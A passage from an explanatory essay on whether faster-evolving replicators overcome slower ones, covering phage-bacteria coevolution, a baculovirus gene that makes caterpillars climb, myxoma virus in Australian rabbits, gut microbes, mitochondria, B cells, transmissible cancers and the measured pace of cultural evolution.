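The extra changes were concentrated in four genes whose proteins probably help the phage attach to a bacterium. A higher mutation rate or a smaller population would have affected the whole genome, and phage numbers did not differ significantly between the two treatments. Selection by the evolving bacteria therefore best explains the changes. Similarly, the RNA virus Qβ accumulated mutations about three times as fast when its bacteria could evolve too, according to *Ongoing phenotypic and genomic changes in experimental coevolution of RNA bacteriophage*.

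Paterson and colleagues' experiment shows that conflict causes rapid evolution, but not that rapid evolution wins conflicts. It does show the disadvantage of falling behind, since none of the phages that had adapted to unchanging bacteria could infect any of the bacteria that had coevolved. Morgan and Buckling (2006), whom Paterson and colleagues cite, tested the effect of speed more directly. They found that the relative number of generations of phages and bacteria did not influence how well the phages were adapted to their local bacteria.

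Bacteria sometimes evolve resistance that phages cannot overcome. In early experiments with *E. coli*, according to the review *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes*, the phages overcame the bacteria's resistance at most once. The bacteria then changed the surface molecules to which the phages attached, and the phages never overcame that change. Lenski and Levin attributed this to an imbalance, in that many different mutations can alter or remove a surface molecule, while few or none may let a phage attach to what is left. Producing new variants quickly does not help a phage if none of the possible variants works. *P. fluorescens* and Φ2 kept evolving against each other for much longer, so the imbalance depends on the bacterium and phage involved.

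### A gene that makes caterpillars climb

A parasite can also change its host's behavior. The caterpillars of the spongy moth, *Lymantria dispar*, normally feed in the treetops at night and spend the day in bark crevices or on the ground, where birds are less likely to find them. Caterpillars infected with a baculovirus climb to the top of the tree and die there. Their bodies liquefy, and rain washes millions of virus particles onto the leaves below.

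Hoover, Grove and colleagues, in *A Gene for an Extended Phenotype* (2011), traced the climbing to the virus gene *egt*, which encodes an enzyme that inactivates the caterpillar's moulting hormone by attaching a sugar to it. The team infected newly moulted caterpillars with one of six versions of the virus. Two were natural strains with *egt* intact, two had *egt* disabled by an inserted gene, and two had a working *egt* restored. Other caterpillars received a virus-free injection. Each caterpillar lived in a tall bottle with food at the bottom and a screen to climb, and the team recorded how high the infected ones were when they died.

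Caterpillars infected with either natural strain died high in the bottle. Those infected with a virus whose *egt* gene had been disabled behaved much the same until late in the infection, then returned to the bottom and died there. Restoring the gene made caterpillars die high in the bottle again, so accidental damage to the virus is unlikely to have caused the difference.

How the gene has this effect is less certain. *Parasitic Manipulation of Host Behaviour* reports that *egt* keeps infected beet armyworm caterpillars alive longer, and that those infected with a virus lacking the gene die before the stage at which others climb. *High-resolution analysis of baculovirus-induced host manipulation in the domestic silkworm, Bombyx mori* reports that deleting *egt* from two other baculoviruses does not change the host's behaviour. Hoover and colleagues themselves allowed that the enzyme might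 work partly by keeping caterpillars healthy enough to go on seeking leaves.

The virus clearly steers the caterpillar, however *egt* works, and it also captures the caterpillar's resources. Infected caterpillars stop moulting and grow unusually large, and *Baculoviruses* reports a yield of more than 10 million virus-filled protein capsules per milligram of tissue. But the virus may not owe its control to fast mutation. *The Baculovirus Uses a Captured Host Phosphatase to Induce Enhanced Locomotory Activity* reports that baculoviruses appear to have acquired from an ancestral host both *egt* and a second gene, which makes caterpillars roam. If so, the faster replicator copied genes that had evolved in the slower one.

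### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

Myxoma virus nearly wiped out one of its hosts, the European rabbit, and then became less lethal. In its natural host, a South American rabbit called the tapeti, the virus causes a harmless skin lump, from which mosquitoes and fleas carry it to other animals. In European rabbits it causes myxomatosis, which is usually fatal. *Genomic and phenotypic characterization of myxoma virus from Great Britain* explains that viral proteins that had evolved to hold off the tapeti's immune system overwhelmed the European rabbit's.

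European rabbits spread across Australia after 1859 and became its worst vertebrate pest. According to *Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses*, the first attempts to control them with myxoma virus failed, partly because they took place in dry country without mosquitoes. Later trials used wetter areas. In December 1950 the virus began spreading from the Murray Valley, and it covered much of south-eastern Australia that summer. *Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* reports that the virus reduced rabbit numbers by more than 90%.

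The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues collected viruses from the field over the following decades and tested them on laboratory rabbits, which had not evolved resistance and so served as a fixed standard. The released strain killed an estimated 99.8% of them. *Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years, strains that killed 90–99% had become the most common in the field, even though people were still releasing more lethal ones. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* gives a fatality rate of 60–95% for the strains that later dominated. Rabbits infected with these strains lived longer, so mosquitoes had more time to pick up the virus.

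The rabbits also evolved. After successive annual outbreaks, Fenner's group infected young wild rabbits with a weakened field strain, and a smaller share of them died each time. The virus then appears to have evolved in response. Strains collected in the 1990s caused a different disease in laboratory rabbits, in which the immune system collapsed, and some killed faster than the strain released in 1950. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways* interprets this as an adaptation to the wild rabbits' resistance. Intermediate virulence was therefore a stage in the continuing evolution of both virus and rabbit, and strains of intermediate virulence still killed most of the laboratory rabbits they infected.

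### Why a virus may spare its host

The usual explanation for the virus's decline in lethality is a trade-off between virulence (the harm a parasite does) and transmission. Epidemiologists measure a parasite's success by the number of new infections that one infected host causes when nearly everyone else is susceptible:

R₀ = β / (α + γ)

β is the rate at which an infected host infects others, α is the rate at which the infection kills, and γ is the rate at which hosts recover. Deaths from other causes are left out for simplicity. The average infection lasts 1/(α + γ), and the share of infected hosts that die is α/(α + γ).

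If the transmission rate β were fixed, the most successful virus would be harmless, since killing the host only shortens the infection. But a virus has to multiply to spread, and multiplying damages the host. For illustration, suppose that β is proportional to α^0.7, so that doubling the death rate α raises transmission by 62%, and that 3% of infected rabbits recover each day.

| Death rate per day, α | Fatality rate | Average days infected | Transmission per day | New infections per rabbit |
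|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25% | 25 | 0.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.07 | 70% | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.27 | 90% | 3.3 | 2.6 | 0.86 |

The last two columns are relative to the middle row. The mildest virus spreads too slowly and the deadliest kills too soon, so selection favours the one that kills 70% of its hosts. If β is proportional to α^c, R₀ is highest at α = cγ/(1 − c), where the fatality rate equals the exponent c. A trade-off can therefore favour a virus that kills most of its hosts if transmission rises steeply enough with harm.

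The model also suggests why resistance might make the virus more dangerous. If wild rabbits evolve to recover twice as fast, the death rate that is best for the virus doubles to 0.14. The virus still kills 70% of the wild rabbits, but it now kills 82% of laboratory rabbits, which recover at the old rate. The change in the 1990s went in the same direction, though the real strains also differed in how they caused disease.

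The trade-off restrains a parasite only if the host's death ends transmission. A baculovirus gains nothing from keeping its caterpillar alive, because it spreads from the corpse. The harm must also be linked to transmission in that particular host. When a virus enters a new species, its first effects may be accidental, as myxoma's extreme lethality in European rabbits was. Competition inside the host also weakens the restraint. If several strains share a rabbit, one that multiplies faster makes up more of the virus that mosquitoes pick up, while all the strains lose when the rabbit dies sooner. Selection can then favour more harm than would be best for a strain alone in the rabbit.

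### Lives and dinners

The trade-off does not explain why rabbits evolved resistance so quickly. One possible reason is the life-dinner principle, which Dawkins and the zoologist John Krebs named in 1979. A rabbit that fails to escape a fox loses its life, but a fox that fails to catch a rabbit loses only a meal. Selection for speed is therefore stronger on rabbits than on foxes. In the breeder's equation, the side with more at stake has the larger selection differential, S.

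Myxomatosis selected very strongly for resistance in rabbits. If an outbreak kills all but the most resistant tenth, S is about 1.75 standard deviations. With a heritability of 0.2, the next generation's average resistance rises by 0.35 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 in the earlier example of bacteria and humans. Luck also affects which rabbits survive, so the true rise would be smaller. Even so, a few outbreaks could raise resistance substantially if some rabbits already carried variations that provided it. A population that had to wait for new mutations would have responded much more slowly.

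The principle works best for predators and prey, which often have generations of similar length, because stronger selection cannot make up for a very large difference in generation time. With parasites, the principle often favours the faster-evolving side, because a phage that cannot infect a bacterium leaves no descendants, while many bacteria never meet a phage. Lively (2018) reviews models in which parasites are more likely to be adapted to their local hosts if they are under stronger selection than the hosts or move between populations more.

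The principle also suggests why caterpillars have not evolved to stop climbing. A dying caterpillar will leave no offspring wherever it dies, so a gene that kept it on the ground could spread only by protecting relatives that feed on the leaves below. Selection to avoid or survive infection should therefore be much stronger than selection to resist being steered once infection is certain to kill.

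### Gut microbes on a leash

Most microbes that live in and on animals do no harm, and many help their host, for example by digesting food that it cannot or by keeping out dangerous species. Foster, Schluter and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of the host microbiome as an ecosystem on a leash*, argue that selection on the microbes alone would not usually produce such help. A strain that makes a nutrient for its host has fewer resources for growth. In a simulation they describe, a strain that grew 1% faster displaced its rival within days. The gut contains hundreds to thousands of strains, so those that contributed nothing would also benefit from a healthier host.

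The host is in a different position because there is only one of it. It can influence the whole community and receives the benefit when it does. Foster and colleagues therefore expect strong selection on hosts to control their microbes, and they describe four means of doing so:

- **Controlling immigration.** Stomach acid kills many of the microbes that an animal swallows. Human breast milk contains sugars that babies cannot digest but some bacteria can.
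- **Keeping microbes in compartments.** Mucus and antimicrobial proteins keep most gut bacteria away from the cells of the gut wall.
- **Monitoring.** Receptors detect bacterial molecules in places where bacteria should not be, and other sensors detect damage to cells.
- **Targeting.** The gut wall secretes mucus containing complex sugars, which favours bacteria that can digest complex carbohydrates. Legumes cut off nutrients to a root nodule if the bacteria inside stop supplying nitrogen.

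Legumes show how a slow host can control a fast partner. A host that recognises harmful microbes by their surface molecules has to keep up as those molecules change, but a host that responds to what microbes do can use the same rule for much longer. However else a legume's bacteria change, they lose their food if they stop supplying nitrogen. Fast evolution then brings them closer to what the host rewards, unless they evolve a way to get the food without supplying nitrogen. The host domesticates the bacteria in this way without any foresight. This differs from the Red King effect, in which the slower partner can gain without controlling anything.

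Competition among microbes makes it easier for the host to control them. A strain that used resources to manipulate the host would lose ground to strains that did not. Foster and colleagues therefore expect microbes to manipulate hosts mainly where they face few competitors. *Wolbachia*, for example, is a bacterium that lives inside insect cells and passes from mothers to offspring. In some insects it kills males, which cannot transmit it. Faster-evolving partners may therefore be less dangerous to a host that has many of them.

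The leash explanation has several weaknesses. Some strains of *Salmonella* thrive in the inflammation that the gut uses to attack them. Foster and colleagues think that controlling every strain is probably impossible, and they knew of no evidence that mammals and their helpful microbes had each adapted in response to the other. Some benefits may also need no control. *Bacteroides ovatus*, a gut bacterium, breaks down a carbohydrate and feeds other species, which help it in return. This gives it an advantage even outside the host, so the data fit an ecosystem with or without a leash. *The role of animal hosts in shaping gut microbiome variation*, a review that supports the leash idea, adds that chance, changes in the environment and interactions between microbes also have a large influence.

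Other biologists treat a host and its microbes as a single unit of selection, called a holobiont, which would mean there is no conflict for either side to win. *Host control and the evolution of cooperation in host microbiomes* argues against this view for communities as diverse as the mammalian gut's, but its models predict that effective host control can bring the two sides' interests closer. A host may also benefit from its microbes' faster evolution. Henry, Bruijning and colleagues (2021) point out in *The microbiome extends host evolutionary potential* that microbes can shift the average of a host trait and change how much it varies. If offspring inherit some of that variation along with the microbes, selection on hosts has more variation to act on.

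### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* Microbes accumulate substitutions hundreds to millions of times faster than humans, but nobody has measured the rate of adaptation on both sides of a long natural conflict. Rabbits and myxoma virus both changed measurably within a few years. There is no overall winner, and some of the *E. coli* populations that stopped their phages for good did so despite having the slower-mutating genomes.

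2. *What did it come to control?* Viruses capture the machinery of the cells they infect, and the baculovirus also steers its caterpillar. No microbe in these cases has displaced its host's genes. In root nodules, and less completely in the gut, the host domesticates the microbes.

3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* Mutator bacteria show that speed can help in a conflict, at least for a while. Range of variation explains why some phages lost, and dependence limits how deadly a virus can profitably be when it needs a living host to spread. The baculovirus probably took its means of steering from a host, so its success is poor evidence for speed.

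4. *What did the slower side do in return?* Rabbits evolved resistance under intense selection, and bacteria changed the molecules that phages use or raised their own mutation rates. Animals and plants also evolved ways to exclude harmful microbes and feed useful ones. The dying caterpillar has no known defence against being steered, and selection gives it little reason to evolve one.

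## Mitochondria, immune cells and tumours: fast evolution inside one body

The bacteria in a root nodule can return to the soil, and gut microbes can move to another animal. Mitochondria, antibody-producing immune cells and tumours cannot leave the body so easily, which gives the body's own genes more ways to control them. Mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, usually pass from mother to offspring inside the egg, while the immune cells and tumours normally die with the body. In most animals, all three mutate faster than the genes that parents pass on in the cell nucleus, but those nuclear genes control the mitochondria and immune cells and usually outlast the tumours.

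### How mitochondria lost most of their genes

Mitochondria descend from bacteria that began living inside another single-celled organism more than 1.8 billion years ago. These bacteria probably had thousands of genes. Over 99% of them have since disappeared or moved to the nucleus, according to *Mitochondrial genomes revisited* (Butenko, Lukeš and colleagues, 2024). The table shows how many proteins mitochondrial DNA still encodes, based on that review and *Evolution and maintenance of mtDNA gene content across eukaryotes* (Veeraragavan, Johansen and Johnston, 2024).

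| Organism | Proteins encoded in mitochondrial DNA |
|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of animals, plants and fungi (inferred) | at least 69 |
| *Andalucia godoyi*, a single-celled organism | about 67 |
| Most animals | 13 |
| Malaria parasites and many of their relatives | 3 |
| *Chromera velia*, which lives with corals | 2 |
| Some parasites that live without oxygen | 0 |

Mitochondria contain about 1,400 different proteins, according to *Mitonuclear Interactions in the Maintenance of Mitochondrial Integrity*. In humans, mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 of them, so nuclear genes must encode the rest. Those 13 are all parts of the machinery that extracts energy from food, and none of them copies DNA. Mitochondria therefore depend on nuclear genes to copy their DNA, much as Spiegelman's shortened RNA depended on the experimenters for its replicase.

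Many of the bacterial genes survive in the nucleus. *Unlocking the Complexity of Mitochondrial DNA* reports that about 800 human genes descend from the bacteria, but only about 200 of these encode proteins found in mitochondria. The others now do other jobs in the cell. These genes survived by moving to another molecule, as genes may have done when DNA replaced RNA.

### Fast mutation as a handicap

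*Large Variation in the Ratio of Mitochondrial to Nuclear Mutation Rate* (2017) compares the mutation rates of mitochondrial and nuclear DNA in 4,676 animal species. Mitochondrial DNA mutates two to six times as fast as nuclear DNA in invertebrates such as insects and arachnids, and on average more than 20 times as fast in vertebrates such as birds and scaled reptiles. The ratio is nearly 100 in the water flea *Daphnia magna*, for which *High and Highly Variable Spontaneous Mutation Rates in Daphnia* reports 8.7 × 10⁻⁷ errors per letter per generation in mitochondrial DNA and 9.0 × 10⁻⁹ in nuclear DNA.

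Most of these mutations do not help mitochondria adapt. Selection can remove harmful ones, but in most animals it does so with little or no recombination, the exchange of pieces between DNA molecules. Suppose each mitochondrial genome gains an average of 0.1 harmful mutations per generation, and each mutation lowers fitness by 2%. The share of genomes with no harmful mutations then settles at e^(−0.1/0.02), or 0.7%. In a population of 1,000, that is about seven genomes. If by chance all seven leave no copies, the best remaining genomes have one harmful mutation each, and they can be lost in the same way. Biologists call this process Muller's ratchet. Recombination, which nuclear genes undergo in every sexual generation, can reverse it because two genomes with different harmful mutations can produce one with neither.

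Butenko and colleagues argue that selection cannot directly favour moving mitochondrial genes to the nucleus for protection, because a gene's lower risk of future damage does not make the organism carrying it any fitter now. The one immediate benefit they accept is that the move saves energy, since a cell maintains many copies of its mitochondrial DNA and usually only one nucleus. They nevertheless think that most transfers were slightly harmful at first and spread by chance in small populations.

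The mutation rates can still explain the direction of the move. Fragments of mitochondrial DNA often end up in the nucleus. Occasionally one acquires the sequences it needs to become active and send its protein back to the mitochondria, and the organism then has two working copies of the gene. If one copy is enough, a mutation that disables either can spread by genetic drift. As the calculation for microbes and humans showed, such mutations spread at a rate equal to the mutation rate. If the mitochondrial copy mutates 20 times as fast as the nuclear copy, it has a 20 in 21 (95%) chance of being lost first. Working genes almost never move from the nucleus to the mitochondria, so these losses are nearly always permanent. Bull's simulations likewise suggested that selection would not oppose a gradual transfer of genes from a partner to its host.

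This doesn't mean that the high mutation rates in vertebrates today caused the losses. Most of the losses happened much earlier, and Butenko and colleagues find relatively few changes in the past billion years. *The intriguing evolutionary dynamics of plant mitochondrial DNA* notes that mitochondrial DNA mutates very slowly in sponges and corals, although animals in general have kept much the same small set of genes. Nobody knows how fast mitochondrial DNA mutated when most of the genes moved.

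Some genes have stayed in the mitochondria instead of moving to the nucleus. Some mitochondrial proteins repel water, which makes them hard to deliver from outside. A gene kept inside may also let the mitochondrion respond faster when its energy production changes. Veeraragavan and colleagues compared thousands of mitochondrial genomes and found that genes were more likely to stay if their proteins repelled water or sat near the centre of the energy-producing machinery. No known organism that lives on oxygen clearly survives without any mitochondrial genes, so the nucleus and mitochondria still depend on each other.

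### Inheritance through the mother

Maternal inheritance also limits what a fast-copying mitochondrion can gain. Suppose a mutant copies itself so fast that it takes over every egg it enters, but cuts offspring survival by 10%. If both parents passed on mitochondria, all the offspring of a mutant carrier and a normal partner would carry the mutant. With two offspring per couple, each carrier would leave an average of 1.8 surviving carriers, so the mutant would spread despite the harm. If only mothers pass on mitochondria, the half of carriers that are male transmit nothing, so the average falls to 0.9 and the mutant dies out.

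Maternal inheritance creates a different conflict, because males do not pass on their mitochondria. A mitochondrial gene would therefore benefit from shifting its host's resources from male to female reproduction, even if this reduced the transmission of nuclear genes. Many plants have mitochondrial genes that do this.

### Mitochondria that make plants male-sterile

Most flowering plants are hermaphrodites, which produce both seeds and pollen. *MutS HOMOLOG1 silencing mediates ORF220 substoichiometric shifting and causes male sterility* reports that biologists have found cytoplasmic male sterility, in which a plant's mitochondria prevent it from making working pollen, in more than 150 species. These mitochondria are inherited only through seeds, so the genes responsible spread if the plant uses the energy it saves on pollen to make more seeds, according to *Cytonuclear Genetic Incompatibilities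 in Plant Speciation*.

For example, suppose a hermaphrodite makes 100 seeds and its pollen fertilises 100 seeds on other plants, while a male-sterile plant makes 120 seeds. Male sterility then increases the copies that the plant's mitochondria leave by 20%, from 100 to 120. A nuclear gene has a one-half chance of entering each seed that its plant makes or fertilises, so male sterility reduces the copies it leaves by 40%, from 100 to 60.

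Nuclear genes in male-sterile plants lose more as male sterility spreads. If 80% of the plants are male-sterile, each remaining hermaphrodite fertilises an average of 580 seeds, provided there is enough pollen to fertilise them all. A nuclear gene in a hermaphrodite now leaves 340 copies, while one in a male-sterile plant still leaves 60. Any nuclear mutation that restores pollen production therefore leaves more than five times as many copies as it would if the plant stayed male-sterile.

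Plants have evolved many such restorer genes. Most encode proteins that enter the mitochondria and interfere with the RNA made from the sterility gene. *Comparative genomic analysis of the compound Brassica napus Rf locus* reports that each restorer works against a particular kind of sterility. A new sterility gene can therefore start the conflict again. Restorers can also arise through mutations that damage the machinery mitochondria use to make proteins, as *Mutations in nuclear genes encoding mitochondrial ribosome proteins restore pollen fertility* describes in maize.

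Sometimes both the sterility gene and its restorer spread to every plant. The population then looks like any other population of hermaphrodites, so some past conflicts must be invisible. The sterility reappears only when someone crosses these plants with others that lack the restorer. Plant breeders also use male sterility to produce hybrid seed. A male-sterile plant cannot fertilise itself, so all its seeds are hybrids, which often give higher yields.

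These conflicts arise because mitochondrial and nuclear genes reach the next generation by different routes. A faster mutation rate does not explain how they start, because plant mitochondrial DNA usually accumulates single-letter changes very slowly. The rate differs about 5,000-fold between two of the plants that Veeraragavan and colleagues list, but most of those listed are near the slow end. Sterility genes typically arise when the mitochondrial genome rearranges, joining pieces of existing genes to other sequences.

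### How the body breeds its antibodies

B cells are the immune cells that make antibodies. Each carries a version of its antibody on its surface as a receptor. When a receptor binds part of an invading microbe (the antigen), the B cell can enter a germinal centre, a cluster of dividing cells in a lymph node or similar organ. *System-Level Scenarios for the Elucidation of T Cell-Mediated Germinal Center B Cell* estimates that for some antigens about three founding cells grow to about 1,500 by the seventh day, dividing every 6 to 12 hours. The cells then go through a repeating cycle:

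1. In the "dark zone", they divide and mutate the two genes that encode their receptors. Pae, Schwan and colleagues (2025), in *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting*, give the average rate as one error per 1,000 letters per division. The mutating regions have about 700 letters, so each new cell gains 0.7 mutations on average.
2. The cells replace their old receptors with the mutated version. Stewart, Radtke and colleagues (2018), in *Germinal Center B Cells Replace Their Antigen Receptors in Dark Zones*, found that cells with badly damaged receptors usually die before they leave the dark zone.
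3. In the "light zone", the survivors use their receptors to collect antigen, and present pieces of it to helper T cells.
4. B cells that get enough help return to the dark zone, and those that get the most divide several times. Most cells with weakly binding receptors die.

One error per 1,000 letters is about 80,000 times the human rate per generation, and a B-cell generation lasts half a day at most. To measure what such fast mutation achieves, DeWitt, Vora and colleagues (2026), in *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape*, gave mice B cells with identical receptor genes, immunised the mice with a chicken protein, and examined 119 germinal centres 15 or 20 days later. They also tested 4,145 possible changes to a single amino acid, the building block of proteins, in the receptor. About 36% at least halved the receptor's binding strength or the amount of it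 on the cell surface, while under 4% at least doubled its binding strength.

Despite those odds, binding improved in 117 of the 119 germinal centres. The typical gain was about sevenfold by day 15 and tenfold by day 20. In simulations with the same mutations but no selection, binding fell to about a third of its original strength by day 15 and a fifth by day 20. Most other cases in this area lack a measured rate of adaptation like this one.

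The body also controls when B cells mutate. The descendants of one successful cell can fill a germinal centre of 2,000 cells within days, which takes about 11 rounds of division. If they mutated at the full rate throughout, most would lose what had made their ancestor successful. Pae and colleagues calculated that, at this rate, only 18 of 1,024 cells would still have the original sequence in one of the two receptor genes after ten divisions. They found far more unchanged cells in mice. When they made B cells divide rapidly by increasing T-cell help, the mutation rate fell from 0.95 to 0.17 per 1,000 letters. Mutation occurs mainly during a resting phase that rapidly dividing cells skip. In the team's simulations, B cells that mutated at every division failed to combine rapid growth with better binding.

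Inherited genes set up this process. They encode the enzyme that causes the mutations and guide the development of the T cells that select which B cells divide. They also restrict the mutations largely to the receptor genes and make some changes much more likely than others. DeWitt and colleagues listed 64 highly beneficial amino-acid changes that each required two or three DNA letters to change together. Only one of these appeared in the best B cells they examined on days 15 and 20.

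This is domestication. A B cell can change its receptor, but it can't change what T cells reward, and its mutations don't pass to the animal's offspring. Animals whose germinal centres produce useful antibodies leave more offspring, so selection on the slow genes shapes the conditions under which the fast ones compete. But T cells reward binding, which is only an approximate measure of protection. *The germinal center antibody response in health and disease* points out that antibodies against some parts of a microbe protect better than antibodies against others, so B cells can become very good at binding a part where binding gives little protection.

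### Why most tumours die with their host

The same system can produce cancer. A mutation found in Burkitt lymphoma, a cancer of B cells, slows the breakdown of a protein that drives cell division. Pae and colleagues estimated that mouse B cells with this mutation had divided 13.5 times in the dark zone by day 10, compared with 8.1 times for normal cells. One mutation is not usually enough to cause a tumour, but it can give a cell lineage an advantage that its host did not select for.

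Other cells face restraints too. Most divide only when they receive suitable signals, and many kill themselves if their DNA is badly damaged. The ends of their chromosomes usually shorten at each division until the cells can no longer divide. Immune cells destroy some cells that behave abnormally. A tumour evolves as its cells accumulate mutations that get round these restraints, and selection within the body favours the cells that leave the most descendants.

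But the tumour dies with its host. *Genome Sequencing and Analysis of the Tasmanian Devil and Its Transmissible Cancer* explains that selection favours tumour cells that can divide indefinitely, even though the host's lifespan limits how long they can do so. The next animal's tumour has to start again from normal cells. Defences encoded in the nuclear genes pass from parent to offspring, so they can improve over millions of years. Selection does little, though, to improve a defence that fails only after an animal has finished reproducing, which is one reason cancer is more common in old age.

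### Tumours that became parasites

To outlive its host, a tumour has to get its cells into another animal and survive that animal's immune system, which normally rejects foreign cells. Weinandt, Child and colleagues (2026), in *Atlantic to Pacific*, count one lineage that has done so in dogs, two in Tasmanian devils and at least ten in bivalves (clams, mussels and their relatives). These cancers still carry the genomes of the animals they started in, which died long ago.

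| Host | How the cancer spreads | Effect on the host |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs | Mating | Usually shrinks after three to nine months |
| Tasmanian devils | Biting | Has reduced some populations by up to 80% |
| Soft-shell clams | Cells drifting through seawater | Often fatal, with past outbreaks infecting up to 90% of clams |

The dog cancer is the oldest known transmissible cancer in mammals, with estimates of its age ranging from about 4,000 to 11,000 years. *Mitochondrial genetic diversity, selection and recombination in a canine transmissible cancer* reports that it has taken mitochondria from its hosts at least five times. Metzger and Goff (2016), in *A Sixth Modality of Infectious Disease*, suggest that this may help it escape Muller's ratchet. Gori, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Horizontal transfer of nuclear DNA in transmissible cancer*, found that one branch of the cancer had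 also acquired a piece of nuclear DNA about 15 million letters long from a host. At a class of sites that mutate at a steady rate, the piece had gained 6.9 × 10⁻⁴ mutations per site. Dividing by the cancer's rate of 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ per site per year dates the transfer to about 2,000 years ago.

Fast mutation was probably less important than having a route to new hosts. The first devil cancer has a fairly stable genome, yet it has spread across more than 90% of Tasmania since the 1990s. Devils often bite one another, and their low genetic diversity may have helped the foreign cells avoid rejection. The cancer's cells also display fewer of the surface molecules that immune cells use to recognise them. By contrast, *Centuries of genome instability and evolution in soft-shell clam, Mya arenaria* describes a cancer whose genome has kept rearranging for more than 200 years.

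The clams may be evolving a defence. On the east coast of North America, where the cancer has long circulated, 1–5% of clams now have it. In about half of those clams, the cancer does not progress, for unknown reasons. Weinandt and colleagues found that the same cancer had reached Puget Sound on the west coast, where the clams had no known history of exposure. At one site, it was present in 27 of 60 clams in 2022 and 22 of 27 in 2024. The contrast suggests that the eastern clams have evolved some protection, but the western clams also interbreed with a Japanese species and live in different conditions, which could also explain the difference.

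Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, treats transmissible cancers as new evolving populations that arose inside an existing organism. He also considers whether something similar could happen with humans and AI. He contrasts these cancers with lineages that merge into a new individual because their parts can reproduce only together, as happened with mitochondria and their hosts. Mitochondria benefit when their host has daughters, whereas a transmissible cancer can spread from a host that has no offspring.

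### The four questions

1. *Was the winner adapting faster, and by how much?* Usually not. Nuclear genes control mitochondria that often mutate 20 times as fast in vertebrates, although a high mutation rate has not given mitochondria a high rate of adaptation. B cells can improve their binding tenfold in 20 days, far faster than inherited genes could, and remain under those genes' control. Tumours also adapt within a single lifetime, but nearly all of them disappear with their host.

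2. *What did it come to control?* Nuclear genes domesticated both mitochondria and B cells. Nuclear DNA also displaced mitochondrial DNA as the carrier of most of the bacteria's surviving genes. In plants, male-sterility genes capture resources that would have gone into pollen until a restorer stops them. Tumours capture the body's resources, and transmissible cancers go on doing so in one host after another.

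3. *Was speed the cause, or was it fidelity, range of variation, foresight or dependence?* Control over reproduction explains the outcomes best, and it is a form of dependence. Mitochondria need nuclear genes to copy their DNA and usually need an egg to reach the next generation. B cells need help from T cells to keep dividing. An ordinary tumour can multiply without permission but cannot leave its host, while a transmissible cancer can do both. Fidelity also favoured the nucleus as a place to keep genes, and rearrangements gave slow-mutating plant mitochondria the variation they needed to start a conflict.

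4. *What did the slower side do in return?* Nuclear genes took over the copying of mitochondrial DNA, and plants evolved restorers against male sterility. In B cells, inherited genes direct rapid mutation at the receptors and suspend it when it would do the most damage. Animals also have inherited defences that limit cell division and reject foreign cells. Transmissible cancers got past these defences, but the eastern clams may now be evolving new ones.

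## Culture and genes: how fast culture changes and how it has redirected human evolution

Mitochondria and immune cells stay under the control of nuclear genes largely because they cannot reach the next generation without those genes. Culture has other routes to the next generation, because people learn languages, skills and customs from friends, strangers and books as well as from parents. A custom can therefore outlive every family that once practised it. Culture is also the case in which Dawkins and Dyson linked takeover to speed. But few researchers have measured how fast culture evolves, and their results depend heavily on what they compare that speed with.

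### Measuring the speed of culture

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in artefacts with 503 rates of change in the bodies of wild and fossil animals. The artefacts included arrowheads, pots, clay pipes and longhouses, and each rate described a single measurement, such as the thickness of a pot's wall. His unit was the darwin:

rate in darwins = |ln x₂ − ln x₁| / t

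Here x₁ and x₂ are the average sizes at the start and end, and t is the time between them in millions of years. Taking logarithms measures proportional change, so a doubling counts the same for an arrowhead as for a whale. If the average arrowhead widens from 20 to 22 millimetres in 100 years, the difference in logarithms is 0.095. Dividing that by 0.0001 million years gives about 950 darwins.

If the width then stays at 22 millimetres for the next 900 years, the rate over the whole thousand years is only 95 darwins. If the arrowheads shrink back to 20 millimetres instead, the rate is zero. Biologists had long known that measured rates fall as the interval gets longer, because changes reverse and because most traits eventually stop changing. Perreault found the same pattern in culture. It can make recent culture seem to change faster than ancient culture, since recent periods supply most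 of the short intervals. It also undermines Dyson's factor of a thousand, which comes from comparing intervals of very different lengths.

Perreault therefore fitted a line to each set of rates and compared the two over equal intervals.

| Interval | Artefacts, typical change | Animals, typical change | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 months | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
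| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% | 5.7 |

Culture's lead grows slowly with time. If the lines held for the 200,000 years that Dyson considered, far longer than these artefacts cover, the ratio would reach only about 16.

Many of the animals have much shorter generations than people, so they evolve faster than human genes can. Perreault also calculated change per generation, leaving out the fossils and assuming 20 years for a human generation. His fitted lines imply that culture changes about 35 to 40 times as fast as a typical animal by this measure. This figure is better for judging the takeover claim because that claim is about culture and human genes.

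Lambert and colleagues (2020) reached an apparently opposite result in *The pace of modern culture*. According to Inside Science, they measured American pop songs, nineteenth-century novels, articles in a medical journal, and cars sold in the United States. They expressed change in haldanes, or standard deviations per generation, like R in the breeder's equation. They found that the cultural rates were similar to those of many animal populations.

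But the animals were two moths, a snail and Darwin's finches, which biologists had studied in the hope of seeing evolution within decades. According to the paper, as quoted in Scientific American, they represent the "upper limits to the rate of organic evolutionary change". So pop songs change about as fast as some of the fastest-evolving wild animals, and we would expect human genes to change much more slowly. Waring and Wood cite the study as evidence that culture changes faster than genes, although the study concluded that the rates are comparable.

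Lambert and colleagues also found that much of modern culture hardly changes in the long run "because of the action of some constraining force" (quoted in Cosmos). They suspected the force was people's taste. Songwriters can invent something strange every day, but their inventions won't change the charts if listeners keep choosing songs close to what they already like.

Neither study measured the rate of adaptation. Pipe stems can get narrower because narrow pipes are better or by chance, and Perreault's method does not distinguish between the two. It probably also misses some of the fastest changes, because archaeologists often cannot tell whether a village adopted a new style or new people moved in. Perreault doubted that artefacts could stand for institutions or social norms. Premise 3, that the newcomer adapts faster, is probably true of culture and human genes, but these measurements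 do not show that culture adapts a thousand times faster.

### Memetic driving

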